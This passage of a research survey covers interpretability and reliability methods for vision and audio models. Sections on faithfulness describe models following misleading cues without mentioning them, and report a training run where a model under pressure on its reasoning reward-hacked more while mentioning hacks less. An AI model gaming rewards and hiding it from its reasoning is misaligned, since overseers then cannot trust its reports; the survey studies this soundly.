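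These experiments are good evidence that the features affect Whisper's output. They are weaker as explanations, because the classifier chose features that predicted the fault, and nobody had to know what those features meant. An engineer could use the correction without learning why engine noise leads Whisper to write a sentence. A large effect is also not enough to identify the cause. Shifting 25 features in the small model's first layer reduced false acceptances to 0.9%, but it produced more word errors than there were words to transcribe. A convincing test has to change the predicted output and leave the rest mostly intact.

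### Following features from layer to layer

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. Explaining an output also requires knowing how features in one layer affect features in later layers, as the wheel and window units affected the car unit. A cross-layer transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce this computation between layers.

After its attention step, each layer of a vision transformer has a step called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. The transcoder replaces the MLPs. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained transcoders for CLIP. If x_i is the input to the MLP in layer i, the transcoder computes

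z_i = φ(E_i x_i)
ŷ_j = Σ_{i ≤ j} W_{i→j} z_i

where φ keeps only a few features active. The output of layer j is then a sum of contributions c_{i→j} = W_{i→j} z_i from that layer and all earlier ones. Chatzoudis and colleagues give each contribution a share:

share_i = (c_{i→j} · ŷ_j) / (ŷ_j · ŷ_j)

If one layer contributes (5, 0) and another contributes (−1, 0), the output is (4, 0) and the shares are 1.25 and −0.25. The negative share means the second layer partly cancels the first.

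The explanation applies to CLIP only as far as the transcoder behaves like CLIP. Chatzoudis and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP's MLPs with the transcoder and measuring accuracy. CLIP classifies an image from one summary token, which collects information from the patches. When they replaced the MLPs for that token alone in all 12 layers, accuracy on a set of small photographs was 61.74%, compared with 61.65% for the original model. When they also replaced the MLPs for the patches, accuracy fell to 51.12%. The transcoder is therefore a good substitute for the MLPs when processing the summary token but a poor one when processing the patches, where the network would detect a wheel.

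They also tested the shares by removing layers' contributions to the final layer. On one collection of photographs, removing the layer with the largest share lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the four layers with the largest shares left it at 80.6%. On the small photographs, keeping only the top four lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 60.0%, almost as much as removing the top layer, which lowered it to 59.7%. The shares identify influential layers, but a few layers are not always enough to preserve accuracy.

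The transcoder leaves the attention steps unexplained, and Chatzoudis and colleagues have so far traced contributions between layers rather than between named features. Nobody has produced a complete account of a large vision model in this way. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to explain models fully to nearer-term safety work, partly because it was concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

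### Do the features match human concepts?

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct their input accurately using few active features, which does not guarantee that a person will understand those features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features from CLIP and DINOv2 with concepts that people had labelled in photographs of birds and everyday scenes.

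For each concept, software by Klotz and colleagues finds the feature whose activity best matches the labels. It sets aside the labelled images that this feature accounts for, finds the feature that best matches the rest, and repeats this until another feature no longer helps. Up to three features together consistently matched a concept better than one. Klotz and colleagues suggest that a concept such as "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. Their procedure would still miss that split, because it counts the concept as present when any one of the features is active, and the belly feature would also respond to plain bellies.

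A feature can match the labels for the wrong reason, for example because striped birds tend to sit on branches. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as a bird's belly from plain to striped, and checked the edited images. Their score adds how often the features for the new property switch on to how often those for the old one switch off:

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

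If the features for "striped" switch on in 60% of the pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 40%, Δ_add is 0.6, Δ_rem is −0.4 and the score is 1. Autoencoders with random weights scored close to 0, and trained ones scored clearly higher. The trained features therefore respond to recognisable properties, although they matched the labels less well than a classifier trained directly on each concept did.

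In one common design, larger dictionaries of features matched the bird labels better, up to about 2,000 features, but responded less reliably when the labeled property itself changed. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches a label by coincidence. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

On the bird photographs, two of three scores that other researchers use to judge autoencoders barely differed between trained and untrained autoencoders, and the third was higher for untrained ones. A researcher who relied on these scores could easily mistake random features for meaningful ones.

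In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a good description of a feature should let a reader predict where the feature will be active.

1. A captioning model describes each square of a 4 × 4 grid over an image.
2. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate the feature, along with the feature's activity in each square, and proposes a description.
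3. The language model then uses the description to predict the activity in ten other images, five of which activate the feature strongly.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, so good reconstruction does not make features easy to describe. The captioning model may have caused some of the low scores, since a caption leaves out much of what is in a square.

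Chiaburu and colleagues found that the prediction score had no strong correlation with any other measure of interpretability. They also conclude that the standard measures don't correlate with one another, which slightly overstates their results. Three pairs did correlate strongly, though two of those correlations ran in the opposite direction from what the theory behind autoencoders predicts.

There is too little evidence to treat the prediction score as the correct one, though it may be a good substitute for human judgement. The researchers checked it against people, but with only 16 people and two features, one for branches and one for water. On 14 images, the correlation between the language model's scores and people's was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Klotz and colleagues' edited images are a stronger test because they show whether a feature responds when the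 property changes, though only for properties that someone has labelled.

### Whether the units needed untangling

Researchers turned to autoencoders because single units seemed too confusing. Some hoped that units in larger networks would be clearer. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with people. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. After collecting more than 130,000 answers about nine networks, the researchers found that larger models and larger datasets did not make units easier to interpret. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent ones appeared to be harder.

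Some researchers now think the field gave up on units too soon, based partly on evidence from language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a unit and what it adds to the output. One unit was active for questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, because the program is called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own units can describe its computation with as few active parts as an autoencoder's features. Working with the units directly would avoid both reconstruction errors and features that change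 with the random start.

Cammarata, who helped publish the original work on circuits, makes the same case for vision models. Cammarata argues that InceptionV1's later layers were hard to interpret because problems in the network's design overloaded them and weak tools made them look messier than they were, not because of superposition. Almost none of the units in the last layer had been easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of them are after later improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data.

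This is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' results, since many of the networks they tested had newer designs. Better tools may explain some of the difference, because their participants had only example images to work from. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Repeating the experiment with the improved InceptionV1 would test it directly.

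## The case for having the model explain itself in words

A researcher who finds a feature inside a network still has to name it, but some models can explain their outputs in words because they take an image or a recording and write text. A vision-language model might report fluid around the left lung and add that the sharp angle at the bottom of that lung is missing from the X-ray. A doctor can check that explanation against the image without understanding gradients or autoencoders, and can ask the model what else might hide the angle.

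Words can also express what an attribution map cannot. A map could highlight the corner of the lung, but not show that something is missing there. Developers already have many models write out their reasoning because it tends to improve the answers. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) suggests that this may provide some interpretability "for free".

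Developers can also make the text easier to inspect. *Audio-Mind* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sound and records each stage of its work separately, so a person can see where it made a mistake. The system scored 66.5% on a standard rubric for the quality of written reasoning, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3.5-Omni, a general audio model. But well-written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

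### How the input reaches the language model

A typical vision-language model processes an image in three steps.

1. An encoder, often a vision transformer, produces one list of numbers per patch. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 × 14, gives 256 lists.
2. A small connecting network converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model takes these lists together with the question and writes its reply one token at a time.

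Audio-language models have a similar design. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (Mousavi, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes them as audio encoders joined to language models already trained on text.

The choice of each token depends on the input, the question and the text so far. If x is the image or recording, q the question, r the written reasoning and a the answer, a model that reasons first chooses its answer from

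p(a | x, q, r)

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning can change the answer, but the image can also affect the answer directly. A model that answers first chooses the answer a from p(a | x, q), where x is the image and q is the question, and then writes its justification r from p(r | x, q, a), so the justification cannot have influenced the answer. The justification may still be accurate, but the model may equally be giving the reasons people usually give for such an answer, which it learned from human writing.

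*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) describes two ways that reasoning written before an answer can fail to explain it. The steps may rationalise an answer the model had already reached, or they may look coherent but have no causal link to the answer.

### Crops and boxes as part of the reasoning

Some models also use pictures in their reasoning. Such a model writes the coordinates of a box partway through its text. Software crops and enlarges that part of the image, and the encoder turns the crop into new lists of numbers for the language model. This can recover small details, and it gives the reader an exact place to check.

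But the crop may have little effect on the answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested models trained to mix visual and written steps. Altering the written steps changed the answers significantly, but altering the visual steps left them nearly unchanged. The researchers attribute this to the training, which rewarded models for including visual steps in the right format without checking whether those steps were correct. They reduced the problem by training models to produce small visual parts that are enough on their own to give the right answer.

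### Adding a misleading cue

One test of faithfulness adds a cue that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the model's text mentions the cue. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single image of coloured polygons.

1. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, for the colour of the eight-sided polygon. It chose option D, purple, which was correct.
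2. They added a cue in favour of option C, red. In one version this was a written hint, and in another it was a set of marks on the image. The polygon stayed purple.
3. They asked again, and with either cue the model chose C.
4. They read its reasoning, which described the polygon as red and mentioned neither the hint nor the marks.

Only the cue had changed, so it must have caused the switch. But someone who read the reasoning would conclude that the model had simply seen a red polygon.

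The researchers then compared the marks alone with the marks plus the hint on 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without cues.

| Model's response | Marks only | Marks and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue and mentioned one | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the cue without mentioning any | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted the cue and mentioned one | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted the cue without mentioning any | 3 | 1 |

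Adding the hint raised the number of wrong answers from 44 to 49 but reduced the number of unexplained ones from 40 to 6. Counting only the unexplained errors would have made the model seem to improve. Most of the explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49 given for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the hint and 8 mentioned the marks, although the marks alone had misled the model on 44 of the same scenes.

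A prompt that told the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge cues reduced unexplained errors from 6 to 0 on 40 polygon scenes, but the model still followed the cue in 39 of them.

Newer commercial models also followed the cues. With both cues on the polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave the suggested wrong answer in 20 of 42 scenes and mentioned a cue every time. GPT-6 Luna gave the suggested wrong answer in 12 of 34 scenes and left the cues out of half its explanations. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On photographs with recoloured objects, it never followed them in 48 cases. The samples are small, but how often a model follows the cues depends heavily on the task.

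Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar difference between written and visual cues, using 100 questions about which of two outlined objects was closer to the camera. Models mentioned written hints more often than visual cues, and hardly ever mentioned a thicker outline or an object's position on the left or right, even when these had changed the answer. In a separate test on hair colour, many models mentioned a person's sex, but none acknowledged using it to decide whether the person was blond. The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. If so, written reasoning is a poor way to discover that a diagnosis depends on a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray.

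Some of the texts did contradict themselves. One model described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reader can notice this warning sign without knowing what cue caused it, but such contradictions were less common with visual cues.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, ran a cue test on audio models that judge speech quality. They copied 80 synthetic sentences and changed only the volume, making the copies 6 decibels louder. All five models that compared pairs of clips favoured the louder one, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 means no preference. Human listeners also favoured the louder clips.

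The researchers checked the explanations of one judge, UniSRM, for words about loudness. Its preference for the louder clips was 0.575, so loudness probably decided only a minority of its verdicts, and faithful explanations would mention it only sometimes. Yet "loud" and "volume" never appeared, and "amplitude", "dB" or "level" appeared in only 0.94% of the explanations. All the explanations used general terms such as naturalness, prosody or quality.

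Another judge did name real differences but misinterpreted them. It gave a person's neutral reading of a sentence 9 out of 10 and the same person's sad reading 2 out of 10. In its explanation, it correctly noted the slow pace and pauses, but called the human voice "artificial and robotic".

### Removing the evidence that the text cites

Suppose an audio model labels a clip "ambulance" and its written explanation cites a siren between the third and fifth seconds. A tester can silence those two seconds and run the model again, then silence a different two seconds of the original clip and compare the results. If the siren was the real reason, removing it should make "ambulance" much less likely, and removing the other stretch should matter less. If the answer doesn't change, the siren may still have been a real reason, because the clip may contain other good evidence, such as a paramedic speaking.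 For an image, the tester can cover the region that the text describes.

Removing one sound from a real recording is difficult, so for *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) mixed separate recordings themselves, which let them leave out any sound exactly. They asked eight audio-language models whether a particular sound was present, and the models correctly answered yes 18,911 times. When the researchers removed the sound and repeated the question, the models still answered yes in 27.3% of those cases. Part of this may be a general tendency to say yes, since the models also answered yes to 23.6% of a separate set of questions about sounds that were never in the mixtures.

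For one recording that mixed a creaking door with footsteps, Qwen3-Omni-30B favoured the answer "yes, a door is creaking" by odds of about 38 to 1. Removing the creak reduced the odds to 18 to 1, but removing the footsteps reduced them to 2.4 to 1. The models in this experiment answered with only a single letter. If Qwen3-Omni had added "I can hear a door creaking", it would have described the original recording correctly but explained its answer poorly.

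Mousavi and colleagues examined written reasoning. In their most extreme test, they replaced the whole recording with silence, and a separate language model compared the new reasoning with the original on a scale from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). Reasoning based on the recording should change when the recording disappears, so a lower score is better. On a set of 1,000 clips, the average was 3.65 for Audio Flamingo 3 and 3.39 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Some similarity is expected because both texts discuss the same question, but Audio Flamingo 3 often described sounds that were not there. Qwen2.5-Omni more often wrote that it could hear nothing, and its score on animal sounds was only 2.35.

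### Rewriting the reasoning

In a third test, the tester leaves the image or recording unchanged, edits the model's written reasoning, and has the model answer from the edited version. Mousavi and colleagues made four kinds of edit.

| Edit | Expected result if the answer depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the text without changing its meaning | Answer stays the same |
| Cut off the end | Answer often changes |
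| Insert mistakes | Answer often changes |
| Replace words with meaningless filler | Answer often changes |

Both audio models largely behaved as expected. Rephrasing rarely changed the answer, and the other edits changed it more often the more text they damaged. The researchers concluded that the answers generally followed the reasoning, even though the reasoning was only loosely tied to the sound. A model can therefore pass this test while reasoning from sounds that aren't in the recording.

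Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL a set of 50 photographs with recoloured objects and misleading cues, and supplied different text before each answer. They found that the model's answer may follow only one part of that text.

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers, of 50 |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning with the cues present | 3 |
| The model's reasoning without the cues | 30 |
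| Only the model's answer without the cues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without the cues, edited to remove the answer | 1 |

Good reasoning seemed to correct the model, but naming the answer worked better, and the reasoning barely helped when the answer was left out. The edited text was mostly general strategies, so more specific visual reasoning might have helped. The influence of the stated answer could also explain some of the audio results, because cutting text from the end tends to remove the conclusion first.

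Balasubramanian and colleagues have a more general objection to this kind of test. The edited text differs from what the model would normally write, and something hidden in the network may determine both the reasoning and the answer.

### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

Testers cannot check a justification by rewriting it in this way, because the model has already given its answer. They can still add cues or remove the cited evidence. None of these experiments compared a model's reasoning before an answer with its justification afterwards, so there is only indirect evidence about which is more faithful.

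The closest comparison comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues, who studied models trained in different ways. Some, including Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for reaching correct answers after writing out their reasoning. These models mentioned the cues that had misled them far more often than the others. The rate was close to zero for ordinary models and for models trained to imitate examples of reasoning, although both also wrote their reasoning first. This suggests that written reasoning reveals more when training has made it useful for reaching the answer. However, the models also differed in size, developer and other ways.

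Training can make written reasoning less informative too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google tracked reward hacks, ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

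Over the same run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. Under this pressure, the model evidently learned to write less about the hacks rather than to use fewer of them.

This test did not involve vision or audio. But vision-language and audio-language models also write their reasoning one token at a time, so a developer who penalised them for mentioning a hospital tag could get the same result.

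## The case for showing reliability instead of reasons

A doctor who asks for an explanation usually wants to know whether to act on the output. Some researchers think reasons are a poor guide to this. They would rather test the model thoroughly, tell users how often it is right, and warn them when a particular output is doubtful.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued for this approach in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), saying that explanations could help developers study a model's general behaviour but not help a doctor decide about one patient. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), the reason is that users often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. A map that highlights an infected patch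 of lung does not show whether the network responded to the infection or to the edge of a rib, and a doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was the infection. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended rigorous testing, including at other hospitals, and advised against requiring explanations.

HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* describes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call what users gain from post-hoc explanations "ersatz understanding". Other critics point out that doctors prescribe effective drugs without knowing how they work. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some experimental support for putting accuracy first. In its test of an AI assistant with 22 clinicians, the assistant's accuracy significantly affected the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, but the format of its explanations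 did not.

The main reply is that average accuracy does not reveal a shortcut in an individual case. Suppose a pneumonia model relies entirely on the metal letter that marks bedside X-rays. In a test of 1,000 X-rays, the letter leads to the right answer for 950 patients and the wrong one for 50. The model is 95% accurate, but a doctor cannot tell from that figure whether the next patient is one of the 50. A faithful map would highlight the letter. Testing at a hospital that doesn't use such letters would also expose the problem, but it might not expose a model that relies on chest drains, since hospitals everywhere use them.

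Cinà and colleagues add that researchers can both test a model and explain it. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients are often unrepresentative, so an explanation that exposes an implausible model before a trial could save a lot of effort. But they concede that the objection to explaining single cases applies mostly to images. Their counterexample is a health record, in which a blood sugar reading, unlike a pixel in an image, means something by itself.

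### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the X-ray diagnoses it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) notes that modern networks are not reliably calibrated without adjustment.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Software sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were correct:

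ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Evaluators often use ten or more groups, but two are enough for an example.

| Group | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 |
| Lower confidence | 40 | 0.70 | 26 | 0.65 |

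The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This model is overconfident by eight percentage points on average.

A model can have a low ECE even if it is overconfident about children and underconfident about adults, because the two errors can cancel within a confidence bin. A calibrated model can also be useless. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which patients have it.

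Temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended in 2017, is a simple correction. It divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on examples the model did not train on. With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the ordinary softmax gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Dividing the logits by T = 2 first changes these to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The labels stay in the same order, so the model's answer does not change. Because T is a single number, it cannot correct the opposite errors for children and adults at the same time.

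Calibration also doesn't reveal shortcuts. If the model that relies on the metal letter outputs 95% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated at the hospital where it is right 95% of the time. At a hospital without such letters, the same figure would be badly wrong.

Other methods look for disagreement between predictions, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes two common ones. Deep ensembles compare several separately trained models, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one model repeatedly with different units switched off at random. Widely varying answers suggest that the model has learned too little about images of this kind. Both methods are weaker at detecting ambiguity in the image itself, such as blur that no amount of training could resolve. The review also cautions that a system cannot determine whether its uncertainty estimates are still trustworthy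 in a new clinical setting. Several models trained on the same X-rays may all learn the same shortcut and agree with one another.

### Passing a case to a person

A model can also leave a case to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. In the example above, the model was right in 77 of 100 cases. If it answered only the 60 high-confidence cases, it would be right in 51 of them, or 85%, and people would handle the other 40. The nine remaining errors would be hard to catch, because the model would not have referred those cases to anyone.

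Proving that serious errors are rare takes a lot of data. If a model made a serious error in 1% of severe cases, the probability of seeing none in n cases would be 0.99^n. This falls below 5% only when n reaches 299, so a hospital needs at least 299 severe cases with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Testing several claims at once requires even more cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that chooses prediction sets and clinical actions to limit severe errors, then tests whether the evidence supports the limit. The method could certify a 5% limit for COVID-19 images and for a collection of skin images. It could not certify a 1% limit in any of its three settings, because there were too few severe cases to do so even if the model made no errors.

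### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of labels built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. For example, a developer might choose a rate of 90% for a sound classifier. The standard way to build these sets, conformal prediction, works with any classifier and does not require retraining.

1. Set aside 99 recordings with known labels that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
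2. Give each one the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this 90th smallest score is 0.85.
4. For each new recording, keep every label whose score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new recording probabilities of 0.55 for a siren, 0.25 for a car alarm, 0.12 for a doorbell and 0.08 for a crying baby, the set is {siren, car alarm}. If it gave the siren 0.97, the set would contain only the siren. A longer set shows the user that the model is less certain and what the alternatives are.

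The method works if nothing distinguishes the new recording from the 99 calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label.

A prediction set can contain the correct diagnosis even when the model's top choice is wrong. In four cancer classification tasks, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that it did so in 79.7% of such cases. One breast cancer patient's set contained three labels that differed on the status of HER2. This protein affects the choice of treatment, so the difference signalled that she needed further tests. Longer sets are more likely to contain the right label, so the percentage is informative only alongside the length of the sets.

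### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all cases, not a guarantee for each patient. Suppose nine in ten patients have a common form of a disease, and their sets contain the right label 98% of the time. The sets for patients with the rare form could contain it only 18% of the time, and the overall rate would still be 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. A developer can set a separate threshold for the rare form, but this requires enough calibration cases of that form.

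The guarantee also averages over every set of calibration cases the developer might have drawn. With 99 cases, an unlucky draw can set the threshold too low, and the standard theory implies that the true rate will usually fall between about 83% and 95%. With 999, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds on paper for any number of calibration cases, it can give hospitals a false sense of safety when they have only a few.

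The guarantee also requires new data to resemble the calibration cases. A different scanner or microphone can break it, and the software will keep producing sets without any sign that something has changed.

Even a poor model can meet the target by listing nearly every label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares methods for retinal disease screening. Some of the models it includes produced unadjusted sets that contained the true label at most 0.2% of the time. Conformal prediction brought the rate close to the target even for the model with the largest gap, but it did not correct the model's probabilities. The paper cautions that meeting the target does not show that the sets are clinically useful.

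### How people use prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether people benefit from prediction sets, whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. In their image task, people saw a photograph of a household object for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 labels. One group of 50 people had no help, a second group of 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third group of 50 saw a prediction set. The lists of three and the prediction sets contained the right answer about equally often (95.0% and 94.1%), but the prediction sets averaged only 1.68 labels.

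People given prediction sets were significantly more accurate than people given lists of three labels. People given the lists were not significantly more accurate than people with no assistance. People also did better with the sets on two further tasks, which used text. The benefit was greatest when the set contained only one label, so part of it may come from having fewer labels to consider. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

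Cresswell and colleagues also found that people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help on a few objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets. The guarantee applied only on average, so it did not protect people from the model's poor performance on particular objects.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with ordinary confidence figures. They recruited 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 categories. Twelve of the photographs had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, which the model had not been calibrated for. People saw no prediction, the model's top guess with its probability, its top ten guesses with their probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities. The table gives estimated accuracy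 for four kinds of photograph. "Hard" means the model assigned the true label a low probability.

| Photographs | Top guess | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard, shorter sets | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets of labels helped most on hard photographs, though the differences on the clean ones were uncertain. On easy photographs, a single guess with a probability worked better. In the third group, the model's top guess was wrong for every photograph, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no prediction, who scored 23.6%. In the fourth group, people who saw no prediction scored 52.2%, and the sets, which averaged 91 labels, did not improve on that.

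People can still choose the wrong label when the right one is in the prediction set. When people with prediction sets mislabelled a clean photograph, the set contained the right label 60% of the time. The results on corrupted photographs may also make the sets look somewhat better than they are, because the sets for the hard ones the researchers selected contained the true label 90% of the time, compared with closer to 80% for corrupted photographs in general.

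Designers can also restrict people to the labels in the set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites an image-labelling experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people were more accurate under this restriction than when they could choose any label. The restriction stops people from rejecting good advice, but it guarantees an error whenever the true label is not in the set.

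### Worded uncertainty, marked transcripts and judging first

Many people find probabilities hard to use, so some systems express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) with 404 people who answered medical questions using a simulated AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "it's not clear", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The experiment used only text, but a vision-language model could use the same phrases about a scan. The wording helps only if the model uses it when it is likely to be wrong.

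Software can underline the words in a transcript that have the lowest confidence scores, so that a reviewer knows which parts of the recording to replay. Vertanen and Kristensson tested this in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008) and found that, overall, underlining made people neither faster nor more accurate at finding errors. People with underlined transcripts found more of the underlined errors than people with plain transcripts did, but missed more of the errors that were not underlined. Such misses are a particular concern with speech recognisers that invent fluent sentences, because the invented words can have high confidence scores and so not be underlined.

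An interface can also ask for the user's judgement before it shows the model's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that showed it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance, the tendency to follow a model when it is wrong, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which may discourage companies from adopting them.

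### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested an AI system in routine breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

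Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a system, Transpara, that gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. For scores of 8 to 10, the system could also mark suspicious areas on the image and score each one. Radiologists knew the risk score from the start but read the image once without the marks before turning them on.

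The scores were ranks rather than probabilities, with the scale set by the developers so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations. The trial's early results, from the first 80,000 women, show what the scores meant in practice.

| Risk score | Readers | Marks available | Women | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
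| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists found cancer in only about one in 14 of the women who scored 10 out of 10, a score that someone unfamiliar with the scale might take to mean almost certain cancer. The figures don't test the scores independently, because the radiologists knew each woman's score when they decided whom to recall, and were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, expecting them to become more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones.

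The trial is good evidence that testing can establish a model's value without an account of its reasoning, but it did not isolate the effect of explanations or of the risk scores. The marks work partly as explanations, since they show where the system found something suspicious, but the comparison group had no AI. The scores, the marks and the number of readers all changed together, and any of them could have produced the improvement. All the mammograms were also read at one Swedish centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, and came from one type of machine.

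### What the law asks for

European and American rules for medical AI mainly require information about the system, including its performance, and rarely require the reasons behind a particular output. The EU AI Act classifies many medical AI devices as high-risk. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, providers of these devices will have to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover performance, limitations and human oversight. The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but this right does not apply to medical devices. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not create a general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision either.

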